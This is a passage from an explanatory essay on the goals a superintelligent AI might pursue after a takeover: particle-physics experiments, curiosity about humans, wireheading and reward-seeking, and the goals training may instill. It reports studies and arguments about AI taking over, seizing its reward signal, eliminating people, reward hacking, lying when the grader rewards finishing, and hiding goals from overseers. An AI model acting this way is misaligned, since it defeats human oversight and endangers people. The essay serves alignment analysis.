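Colliding neutrinos would waste far less energy, because they rarely interact. One useful event would take about 4 × 10³⁸ joules, which a complete Dyson swarm could collect in 33,000 years if the accelerator were perfectly efficient. But neutrinos have no electric charge, so the AI would have to accelerate other particles and let them decay into neutrinos. It would probably also want thousands of events, since a single one could easily be a mistake.

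Machines like these would be hard to hide. Nobody has detected a cosmic ray above about 10²¹ electron-volts. Lacki estimates from the lack of extremely energetic neutrinos that long-lived sources as powerful as a whole galaxy must be at least 100 to 330 million light-years apart on average. The expanding civilizations in Hanson and colleagues' model are farther apart than that, so they could all be running such experiments without our having noticed.

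### When it would stop

The case for running an experiment starts from a theorem, published by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1967, that free information never lowers expected utility. An agent that learns the result can always do what it would have done anyway, and sometimes it will find something better to do. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea to notes Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that is itself uncertain, as detector readings always are.

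Suppose an AI can build an ordinary reactor worth 60 units to it or an exotic one worth 100. The exotic one works only if a certain particle exists, which the AI thinks is 50% likely. Without more information, the exotic reactor has an expected value of 50, so the AI builds the ordinary one and gets 60. If it can first run an experiment to find out whether the particle exists, it gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. The experiment is worth the difference of 20 units, so the AI should run it only if doing so uses up less than that.

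If the AI was already 99% sure that the particle existed, it would get 99 without the experiment and 99.6 with it, so the experiment would be worth only 0.6. If the exotic reactor was worth no more than 50 even when it worked, the result couldn't change the AI's decision, so the experiment would be worth nothing.

For an AI interested only in technology, building larger accelerators could stop being worthwhile fairly soon. The Higgs boson, which physicists found at the LHC in 2012, lasts about 10⁻²² seconds, and nobody has found a practical use for it. Particles that take an accelerator ring around the Sun to make might be even less useful. But physicists in 1900 couldn't have predicted the uses of quantum mechanics, and an AI with a long future could accept many failed experiments for one success like that.

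The AI would also have reason to do most of its research early, because a discovery improves everything it builds afterward. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying recipes. Once the improvements became tiny, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. An AI could likewise stop building colliders once further physics research offered little improvement.

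An AI that valued knowledge for its own sake would keep doing research even when the results had no use. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, John Horgan recounts Freeman Dyson's view that a cosmic mind would be such a scientist and that its work would never end. Dyson reasoned from Gödel's theorem that mathematics is inexhaustible, and thought that physics might be too. But the basic laws of physics may be a short list even if their consequences are endless, just as the rules of chess fit on one page although nobody will ever play every possible game. An AI that had completed the list would no longer need colliders, however much mathematics was left.

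It also matters whether the AI wants to know things or enjoys finding them out. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers not to be told who the villain of a crime novel is, because knowing would spoil the book. An AI that enjoyed discovery might likewise refuse a complete physics textbook from a friendly alien. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler reports the usual answer to such cases, that the information was never free because learning it takes away something the agent valued.

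*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also doesn't generally hold for an agent whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities. A superintelligence might well have beliefs like that about physics nobody has tested.

### Thinking instead of experimenting

A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the milder prediction that a superintelligence would generalize from fewer examples than evolution needed, and would be better than people at guessing which facts to look for.

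People certainly learn much less from data than they could. The orbit of Mercury had puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it in 1915, and a superintelligence might have explained it much sooner. But even a superintelligence might need new data to know whether a theory is true. Two theories that differ only at the Planck energy might give predictions for LHC collisions that differ by one part in 10³⁰, and no amount of intelligence can find that difference in data too coarse to show it. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but had to build the LHC to find it, partly because the theory didn't predict its mass.

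Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the AI model Grok, also emphasized experiments in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called reality the best verifier and said an AI that discovers new physics will have to devise an experiment to confirm it. Experiments also take time, and thinking can't always shorten them. *AI 2027* includes this time in its estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and predicts that even a hundredfold speedup will run into diminishing returns.

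The experiments needn't involve giant accelerators, though. Some theories that unify three of the four forces at about a thousandth of the Planck energy also predict that protons decay. Physicists in Japan test this by watching 50,000 tons of water in an old mine. They have seen no decays, which rules out the simplest of these theories. The early universe was also hotter than any machine could be, and may have left traces that better telescopes could detect. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding such alternatives, so it would probably build fewer huge accelerators than we might expect from its curiosity alone. But if it couldn't decide between two theories this way, it would have to build the accelerator or remain uncertain.

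### Experiments that could destroy everything

Good's theorem assumes that an experiment doesn't change the thing the agent cares about. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it's dry, so it's already spent when he needs it.

Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. It could be like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside, which stays there until something knocks it over the rim. If a small region of space dropped to a lower state, a process called vacuum decay, it could form a bubble. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) describes such a bubble as expanding at the speed of light and destroying everything in its path. Nobody would see it coming, because its light would arrive at the same moment as the bubble.

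The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our space is in such a hollow, unless undiscovered particles change the calculation. If left alone, it should stay there for far longer than the universe has existed. The worry is that a particle accelerator might knock it out of the hollow.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered this in 1983 by pointing out that cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years without destroying us, at energies well above those of any accelerator people could build. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, most of the energy only pushes the debris forward, so it takes about 100,000 TeV to match a head-on collision in the LHC. But cosmic rays with that much energy hit the atmosphere all the time. Very occasionally, two cosmic rays also meet head-on in space, and some of those collisions must have exceeded 100 million TeV.

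Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) showed in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival is weaker evidence against frequent vacuum decay than it seems, because observers exist only in places that no bubble of decay has reached. Even if vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, every observer would live in a region that had escaped it so far.

Tegmark and Bostrom's correction uses the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were common, few regions would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They calculate that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years, with 99.9% confidence. They combine this with an earlier safety report's estimate that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as likely as an accelerator to cause a disaster. This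 puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which they call "reassuringly small".

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date isn't evidence of how likely most catastrophes are. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that has already formed, so frequent impacts wouldn't make late-forming planets relatively rarer. He is right, but vacuum decay would wipe out a region whether or not it contained planets yet, and the revised version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the Earth's date only for that case.

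Two of Kent's other objections are harder to dismiss. On the most cautious assumptions, the safety report shows only that accelerators are a tenth as dangerous as nature, not a thousandth. And a risk of one in a trillion per year isn't obviously small when the loss includes everyone alive and all future generations. An AI with very long plans would face a much larger total risk. If it ran an accelerator for a trillion years at that annual risk, it would have a 63% chance of destroying itself.

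The cosmic-ray argument also stops working for big enough machines. It covers the ring around the Sun if radiation limits the ring's collisions to about 10 million TeV. But a collision at the Planck energy would be roughly a hundred million times as energetic as the ones those cosmic rays produce, so their harmlessness would be no evidence that it is safe.

Whether the AI took the risk would depend on its goal. Suppose an experiment would increase everything the AI expects to achieve by a fraction g, but has a probability p of destroying everything. Running it is worthwhile if (1 − p)(1 + g) is greater than 1, which for small numbers means roughly that p is less than g. An AI that wanted as many primes as possible, and expected new physics to give it 1% more of them, would accept almost a 1% chance of destroying the universe. An AI that wanted only to keep one planet safe, and was already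 99.9% sure of succeeding, could gain at most about 0.1%, so it would be more careful despite its more modest goal.

An impatient AI would care less about losing the distant future, but it also wouldn't build an accelerator that takes thousands of years to produce a result. A curious AI might be torn, because the experiment that would teach it the most could also destroy it.

A patient AI might consider waiting until the expansion of the universe had permanently separated its colonies, then running the experiment in only one of them. The bubble could never reach the other colonies, but they could never learn the result either, because no signal travels faster than the bubble.

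Wanting to avoid danger could therefore lead the AI to build fewer accelerators. It could measure the Higgs boson and the top quark very precisely at ordinary energies and use the results to work out how stable space is. If the answer was worrying, the AI would have a strong reason to stop people, its own outposts and any aliens it could reach from running dangerous experiments.

### Whether a curious AI would keep people

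Musk thinks an AI's curiosity could keep people safe. When xAI launched in 2023, its website gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe" (Dezeen). That July, Musk said a maximally curious AI would probably be the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than planets, moons and asteroids (Fortune, 2023).

He defended the idea at greater length in his interview with Patel, arguing that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to see how humanity develops. He said that killing everyone would free up only enough material for a tiny number of additional robots, all much the same, and the AI would lose whatever it could have learned from people. This resembles Christiano's argument that sparing people would take up almost none of an AI's resources, but he adds that the AI would get something in return.

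Patel replied that people may be more interesting than rocks without being the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. He added that humans are interested in the universe but haven't expanded chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees, and conceded that his argument was about probabilities. In an August 2026 speech to the staff of Cursor, a company he had just bought, Musk said that humans won't be able to control AI, according to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*. If so, what happens to humans depends a lot on whether the AI's curiosity gives it a reason to keep them.

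Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, attacked the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he points out, and this rarely turns out well for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer in order to compare it with the other half. It might scan everyone, run cheap simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and then move on to other kinds of mind. Alexander expects it to take the Earth apart in the end for a really big particle accelerator, which the AIs' own Congress would cancel halfway through. (In 1993 the US Congress did this to a half-dug collider in Texas.)

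If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that an AI that valued its own history could keep it as a set of records. It also doubts that a superintelligence would be curious in the human sense. The same site's essay on curiosity argues that an AI could calculate how useful information is likely to be and pursue it without enjoying learning. It could even learn that odd patches of ground are sometimes worth digging up even when there is no obvious reason to. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* likewise distinguishes behavior that looks curious from valuing curiosity. That seems logically right, but If Anyone Builds It allows that language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did, and curiosity would be a natural candidate.

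The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on curious machines since 1990, and his account of self-improving AI, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), still includes artificial curiosity. He is optimistic about people's chances, but for somewhat different reasons from Musk's. In a 2017 interview with BCG, he predicted that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another and have no more reason to kill people than people have to kill all the ants. He argued in a later Metacast interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, that AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and would want to protect life.

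The comparison with ants is not very comforting, since people build roads over anthills without much thought. An AI with no interest in people might leave them alone, but that is different from protecting them. After a takeover, the AI would have no other superintelligence on Earth to interest it, so it might give people more attention than Schmidhuber expects.

Under Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity, that attention would last as long as the AI was still getting better at predicting people. In his designs, an AI gets a reward when it becomes better at predicting or compressing what it observes. It gets bored with random noise, which it can't learn to predict, and with anything it already predicts perfectly. People might stay interesting for a long time, because societies are complicated and small accidents can change their history. But it's hard to believe that a mind capable of building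 accelerators around stars would still be learning much from people after a million years.

Other definitions of curiosity would produce different behavior. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared children, adults and AI agents in a game similar to Minecraft. It measured the variety of situations players visited, how new their observations were, and how much influence they had over their surroundings. Variety rose quickly and then leveled off, while influence kept growing. A superintelligence whose curiosity amounted to seeking influence might find people less useful than machines that did exactly what it wanted.

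Still, no simulation of human behavior could be more accurate than real people, and keeping them alive would use little of the AI's energy. A curious AI might therefore leave one Earth running as a long experiment. It would have much less reason to make the experiment pleasant for the people in it, or to continue it once the results became predictable.

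## Keeping its own reward signal high

A reward signal is the score that training or a built-in mechanism gives an AI for what it does. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. An AI that came to want the score itself might stop doing its tasks, set the score to its maximum and keep it there. People call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains.

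Instrumental convergence predicts that even an AI whose goal is to keep its own reward signal high would want resources and protection. This goal is a hard test of that prediction because holding a number in a computer's memory takes next to no energy, so we might expect the AI to take over the Earth, fix its reward at the maximum and do nothing more.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an AI that can edit its own observations. Everything it observes passes through a "delusion box", which runs any program the AI writes for it. At first the program changes nothing. If the AI receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, it can have the box replace every reward with a 1.

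The AI will do this once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to that, and r the average reward it expects from doing its task. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most Pr + (1 − P), assuming a perfect reward of 1 if there is no box. The AI will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when P rises above 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9.

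An AI that pursues a goal but judges success only by what it observes also uses the box, because it can feed itself the observations that count as success. So does an AI that wants to predict its observations, since it can make them easy to predict. Only an AI that wants knowledge leaves the box alone, because it can't learn much from a program it wrote itself. A superintelligence that wanted to understand physics would have the same reason to run real experiments.

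Ring and Orseau then let the AI's surroundings damage its code. An AI that has set its reward to 1 loses it only if something changes the code, so self-preservation, normally a means to some other end, becomes practically its only goal. Ring and Orseau show this only for a simple case with two possible versions of the code, but the reasoning seems likely to carry over. This AI replaces only its reward and still sees everything else, while the predicting AI has to blind itself to use the box and could miss an approaching danger.

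To avoid this problem, Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that the AI score its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An AI that wanted clean streets would then recognize that editing its camera feed doesn't clean them. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an AI with a bad model would have more basic problems, such as trying to use a pistol as a hair dryer.

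### How an AI might come to prefer the signal

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* in 2022 that an AI could end up controlling its reward even if its designers rewarded it for exactly the right thing. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the AI as its reward.

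So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines the reward, the AI can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the AI works to control what the camera sees.

The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen went through in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

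1. The AI is at least as good as people at guessing where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it sees the value of finding out. Cohen has designed an AI that breaks this assumption on purpose.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias toward the box. A chess program probably would have such a bias, since "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory that includes the Earth and a computer on it.
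4. Experiments take little away from what the AI could otherwise gain.
5. An AI with enough freedom to act could find some way to gain control of its reward, which Cohen thinks would really mean taking over the world.
6. It would beat people who tried to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

After a takeover, the AI has the power described in the fifth and sixth assumptions, so what it does with that power depends on the others. The third looks the most doubtful. Developers might try to create the right bias by holding up pieces of paper to the camera during training and pressing a button to cancel the rewards this produces. Cohen replies that the AI could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. But he thinks it is worth studying whether enough such complications could make the camera theory too complex for the AI to consider.

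Cohen's interviewers asked why the AI wouldn't just change the number in its own memory and leave the world alone. He answered that people would notice and switch it off. That is a good reason to take over, but it doesn't explain what the AI would do once nobody could switch it off. Cohen's explanation for that stage is that a comet might come. The AI can always use more energy to build what he calls an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

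### What more protection is worth

Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 each year, starting now, and can't get more. Each year there is also a chance p that something destroys the signal for good. If all years count equally, the AI can expect a total of 1/p. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)), which can't exceed 100. The AI might also not care what happens after a fixed date.

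| Yearly risk of losing the signal | Total if all years count equally | Total with a 1% discount | Total if only 1,000 years count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 632 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 99.990 | 999.50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10,000,000 | 99.999 | 999.95 |
| None | No limit | 100 | 1,000 |

If all years count equally, cutting the risk to a tenth brings ten times the reward, however small the risk already is. The AI would therefore accept a chance of almost 90% of destroying the signal immediately in return for each such cut. An AI that kept taking this gamble would almost certainly end up with nothing, which is some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would value the future in quite this way.

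With the 1% discount, cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million gains only about three days' worth of reward. The AI would go ahead only if the work had less than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of destroying the signal. The next tenfold cut would require that chance to be ten times smaller. Comet defenses can malfunction and hit the thing they protect, so at some point building more of them would add more risk than it removed.

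An end date has a similar effect. With 1,000 years left, the same cut is worth about five months of reward. With ten years left, it is worth 21 minutes, and a twenty-year project is worth nothing.

As with checking the list of primes, though, the AI won't stop just because the gains are small. If taking a planet apart is perfectly safe and the AI doesn't mind the effort, it will do it for 21 minutes of reward.

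An AI that wanted its reward signal to last forever could never stop improving its defenses. With a constant risk of even one in a billion per year, the signal would eventually fail. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the signal would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. No one knows whether physics allows the risk to keep falling like that.

Much of the early protection would take few resources. If the AI kept five copies of the signal, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and repaired them annually, all five would fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. This would work only if the AI counted a reward in any copy as its own, and it wouldn't protect against a flaw all the copies share. To outlast the Sun, some copies would have to be near other stars. Still, this AI could reach a very low risk with a tiny fraction of the resources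 an AI searching for primes would use.

If the reward had no cap and the AI wanted the number to be as large as possible, it would soon run out of memory to store it. A 64-bit counter goes up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and each extra bit doubles the limit. The AI could turn whole planets into memory to store a larger number.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would compete with the AI "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", and lose. That follows if the AI always wants more protection. An impatient AI with a capped reward would need much less energy, but people might not be much safer, because, as Soares points out, they might build a rival. Unlike a heroin addict, the AI could still think clearly about this threat. Even if the chance of a rival were only one in a billion, a superintelligence could probably get rid of people at less risk than that.

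Some reward-seeking AIs might care only about a very short future. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that wants a high reward on the current "episode", meaning the set of actions that share a reward in training. A takeover is much more plausible if the AI sees its whole period of use as a single episode than if each episode is one small programming job, which leaves little time to take over the world. Reward-seekers that take over are therefore likely to be those that care about a longer future, which also want the most protection.

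### Substitutes for human approval

Training often rewards an AI when people, or programs that imitate them, approve of what it did. An AI might end up wanting the approval itself. The engineered creatures in *AI 2027* that excitedly approve of research would satisfy that desire. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) distinguishes an AI that wants to get reinforced from one that does whatever would be reinforced if training were still going on. After a takeover, the second kind might keep trying to impress a grader that no longer existed, and might well build a new one.

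One reader of *AI 2027* objected that killing everyone and then engineering something human-like looks almost like a mistake, since an AI that wanted human-like company could simply take people's power away and keep them alive. The reply from *AI 2027* was that such an AI would quite plausibly keep nearly everyone alive, perhaps with decent though very strange lives. *AI 2027* deliberately depicts a grimmer outcome, in which nothing in the AI's goals protects the people already living.

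The objection is good if the AI wants only a little approval and isn't particular about it, because eight billion people already exist and feeding them takes few resources. But most of them would disapprove of an AI that had just taken over their planet. The AI could deceive or drug them, or breed creatures that approve of everything. If it wanted as much approval as possible, it would probably breed the creatures.

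It is harder to explain why the AI would use creatures when a program could print "approved" a billion times a second without any upkeep. With that program, the AI would be back to feeding itself a constant 1. It would have reason to use creatures only if it required approval from something alive and roughly human. If it wanted approval from the particular people who trained it, it would have to keep them. If it wanted their honest opinion, based on a true account of what it had done, it couldn't manufacture the approval and would have to act in ways they approved of.

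### Whether trained systems want reward

Kokotajlo gives the main argument that training an AI on reward will make it want reward. An AI that pursues anything else will sometimes score lower than it would by simply trying to score well, and training will push it toward trying to score well. But he acknowledges that such situations may be too rare to matter, and that most people, who also learn from rewards, aren't obsessed with their own brain chemistry. In April 2025 he put the chance that this goal would feature prominently in an AI able to automate research engineering at 50%, while two colleagues put it at 5% and 20%.

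The best-known argument against this is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward is a number the training program uses to adjust the AI, strengthening whatever computations came before it, and not a treat the AI receives. Suppose people press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's thoughts about trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about buttons and neglect the trash. It therefore leaves the button alone, much as most people never try heroin, however rewarding they expect it to be.

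Turner concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would kill everyone and wirehead forever, but he doesn't think real training leads to anything like it. Ring and Orseau modeled their AIs on AIXI, so their result shows what a reward maximizer would do, not whether training would produce one. Turner adds in a footnote that the robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could change its values. An AI that cared only about trash might therefore seize its own reward signal before a takeover. Afterward, with nobody left to retrain it, it could disconnect the button.

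Cohen disagrees with Turner. He argues that an AI that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can tamper with whatever it observes. He also doubts that an AI could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. Unlike Turner's robot, which has one familiar job, Cohen's AI has to discover its goal. Current AI agents are somewhere in between, because they take on new tasks all the time but people usually tell them in words what to do.

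Turner's argument is weaker for language models. His robot has no thoughts about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen them, but a language model has already learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't think training will produce it by itself.

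"Reward hacking" usually means finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. An AI can do this without ever thinking about its reward, so experiments have to distinguish reward hacking from wanting reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, but argues that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe.

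*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) let language models grade their own answers and used the grade as their reward. The grades soon rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed low, most clearly when the task was to summarize a text. When the models graded themselves but the grade didn't affect the reward, reward still tracked accuracy. The first setup is close to a real delusion box, but the result is better evidence about training than about what the models wanted, since training would reinforce giving high grades whether or not the model cared about them.

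Cheating may also lead to other bad behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained a model on documents and then on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model went on to commit sabotage and fake good behavior. The post itself reports cheating without such drastic effects.

The most direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then got a coding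 task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate test, training another model to cheat raised the grader's average influence on its behavior from 33 to 86 percentage points.

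Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because a model can recognize an ordinary test. In one such test, a model sided with the users over the grader and explained that graders would reward this choice. Redwood Research suggests offering an AI real control over its own training inside a sealed-off system to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum, though the AI might not believe the offer.

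These results are strong evidence that models sometimes learn to care what their graders think. They don't show that any model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, meaning one that would choose a high number over a finished task. They also don't show why the models follow the grader. A model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining so that it can pursue something else later. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the common view that o3 was simply seeking reward on each episode, and says of the model that "we can't tell what it is".

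While people are still grading the AI, both motives can produce the same behavior. After a takeover, an AI that wanted reward for its own sake would start building defenses around its reward signal, while one that had sought reward only to protect another goal could ignore graders and pursue that goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists measuring this second kind of reward-seeking as an unsolved problem.

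## Which goals training is likely to produce

An AI might seek reward only to protect another goal, but that goal would also be a product of its training. Developers can't write a final goal into a modern AI the way a programmer sets a thermostat's target. They train it first to predict text and then to do tasks, and its goals develop during that process.

### Six candidates

In the AI Goals Forecast, written to accompany *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo goes through six kinds of goal that training might produce in Agent-3, the predecessor of Agent-4. Agent-3 has learned mostly from games, coding problems and computer tasks that other programs grade. A small part of its training concerns its conduct, and in that part an automated grader compares its behavior with a document of rules that the company has written.

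If the document tells Agent-3 always to be honest, Agent-3 might become honest in exactly the sense the document describes, even when a lie would score better. But graders sometimes miss a lie and score it well, and each time they do, training makes the AI a little more willing to lie. Agent-3 might instead do what its developers intended, including in cases the document doesn't cover. AIs can already work out fairly well what people mean, but an AI can understand an intention without adopting it, and a company's hundreds of employees don't all intend the same thing.

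Kokotajlo thinks a distorted version of these goals is more likely. Agent-3 might still value honesty but come to count a misleading statement as honest if it is technically true. Or, if the document tells it to act in humanity's best interests, it might start to wonder whether humanity would be better off if its own company slowed down. Wondering about this takes time away from the graded task, so training pushes it toward the convenient belief that the company's plans are good for everyone.

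Besides reward, an AI can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had fitted the training equally well, and the network happened to learn the wrong goal. Agent-3 might similarly learn to pursue higher scores, whether or not anyone still uses them.

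Knowledge and resources are natural candidates for this kind of mistake because they help with almost every task. At first, the AI might reason each time that more information would make it more useful. That reasoning takes computation, so training might gradually remove it and leave an AI that gathers information for its own sake, turning an instrumental goal into a final one. Roughly the same thing happens to Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, and it might make an AI curious enough to build colliders.

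Everything else goes into a category called "other". It includes roles that an AI picks up from science fiction about AIs, conclusions it reaches by thinking about morality, and whatever goal is simplest. Most possible goals belong here, including broadcasting prime numbers, but for nearly any particular one it is hard to explain why training would produce it.

Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely different kinds of goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behavior. Each person's estimates can add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals.

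| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted versions of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

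They agree most about an AI that has different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo compares it to a company that maximizes profit until a disaster happens nearby, then puts everything else aside to help. A company that weighed the two goals against each other would instead give part of its profits to disaster relief every year.

This makes behavior after a takeover especially hard to predict. An AI might follow its rules when people can check on it and pursue some other goal when they can't. Kokotajlo also points out that an agent's goals may stay consistent only in the kinds of situation it knows. In a very unfamiliar one, it might abandon them and act unpredictably while remaining just as competent. Having a planet to itself would be extremely unfamiliar to a superintelligence.

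In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland acknowledged that these estimates have little support. He called the AI's exact goal "very hard to predict" and recalled giving the one in the scenario perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The team had tried to work out on a whiteboard what the AI wanted at each point in the story and why. In the version they chose, the AI has competing drives, becomes capable enough to reflect on them, and settles on goals such as knowledge and power as it tries to reconcile them.

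Lifland said the assumption that the AI would be misaligned was probably just the team's median view when they started. He would like a forecasting model for goals, like the one the team has for timelines. It would list the goals that a given training process could produce and estimate how far each test or correction narrows the list. He has tried a very simple version, in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power goes into alignment and how good the company's decisions are. But nobody knows how to work out how a given correction affects an AI's goals, which is the central step.

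### Strange values or familiar ones

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident that training will go wrong. A chapter of their 2025 book is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 4*), and Soares explained the idea in an interview with Clearer Thinking using the example of food. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat healthily in the environment they lived in. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people liked and what was good for them had been small, but it became large once technology let them get exactly what they liked.

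If training for helpfulness left an AI wanting grateful replies, it would help people only until a takeover let it get gratitude from another source, such as the approving creatures in *AI 2027*. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts AIs with "weird, strange, alien preferences", according to PrometheusRoot's piece of the same name. These AIs wouldn't hate anyone, but they would pursue their preferences until humanity was extinct.

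The argument applies even to careful developers, because training can select only for behavior, and many different desires would produce the same helpful behavior in training. Those desires would lead to different behavior only once the AI has far more options, and by then it may be too late to correct them.

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including ones by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill. One common objection to the argument is that evolution is a bad comparison. Evolution had no plan and couldn't inspect its results, whereas developers choose what an AI learns from, test it, and train it again if they don't like what they see. Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison. If somebody had been breeding humans for friendliness, he thinks, they would quite plausibly be friendly across the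 whole range of current human behavior. Dog breeders have managed something like this. (They have also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, which nobody was aiming for.)

Another objection is that language models start by learning to imitate human writing. Before anyone rewards a model, it already has a good idea of what people mean by kindness or keeping a promise. Later training may then only have to pick out one of the characters the model can already play, which sounds easier than building a kind character from nothing. On this view, we would recognize an AI's values, though we might not always admire them.

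These objections make completely arbitrary values less likely, but neither shows that the AI would be safe. Training can select only for behavior that people can observe, and an AI that knows it is being watched can hide its real goals. An AI could also understand what people mean by kindness without being kind, as con artists do. Later training on difficult tasks might erode whatever good character earlier training had selected.

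Familiar values can also be terrible, as human conquerors have shown. In his critique, Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe, which seems a more useful question than whether they will be strange. An AI with very odd tastes might be harmless if it strongly disliked seizing power, while one with an ordinary politician's ambitions might not be if nobody could ever vote it out.

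### Asking models what they would do with power

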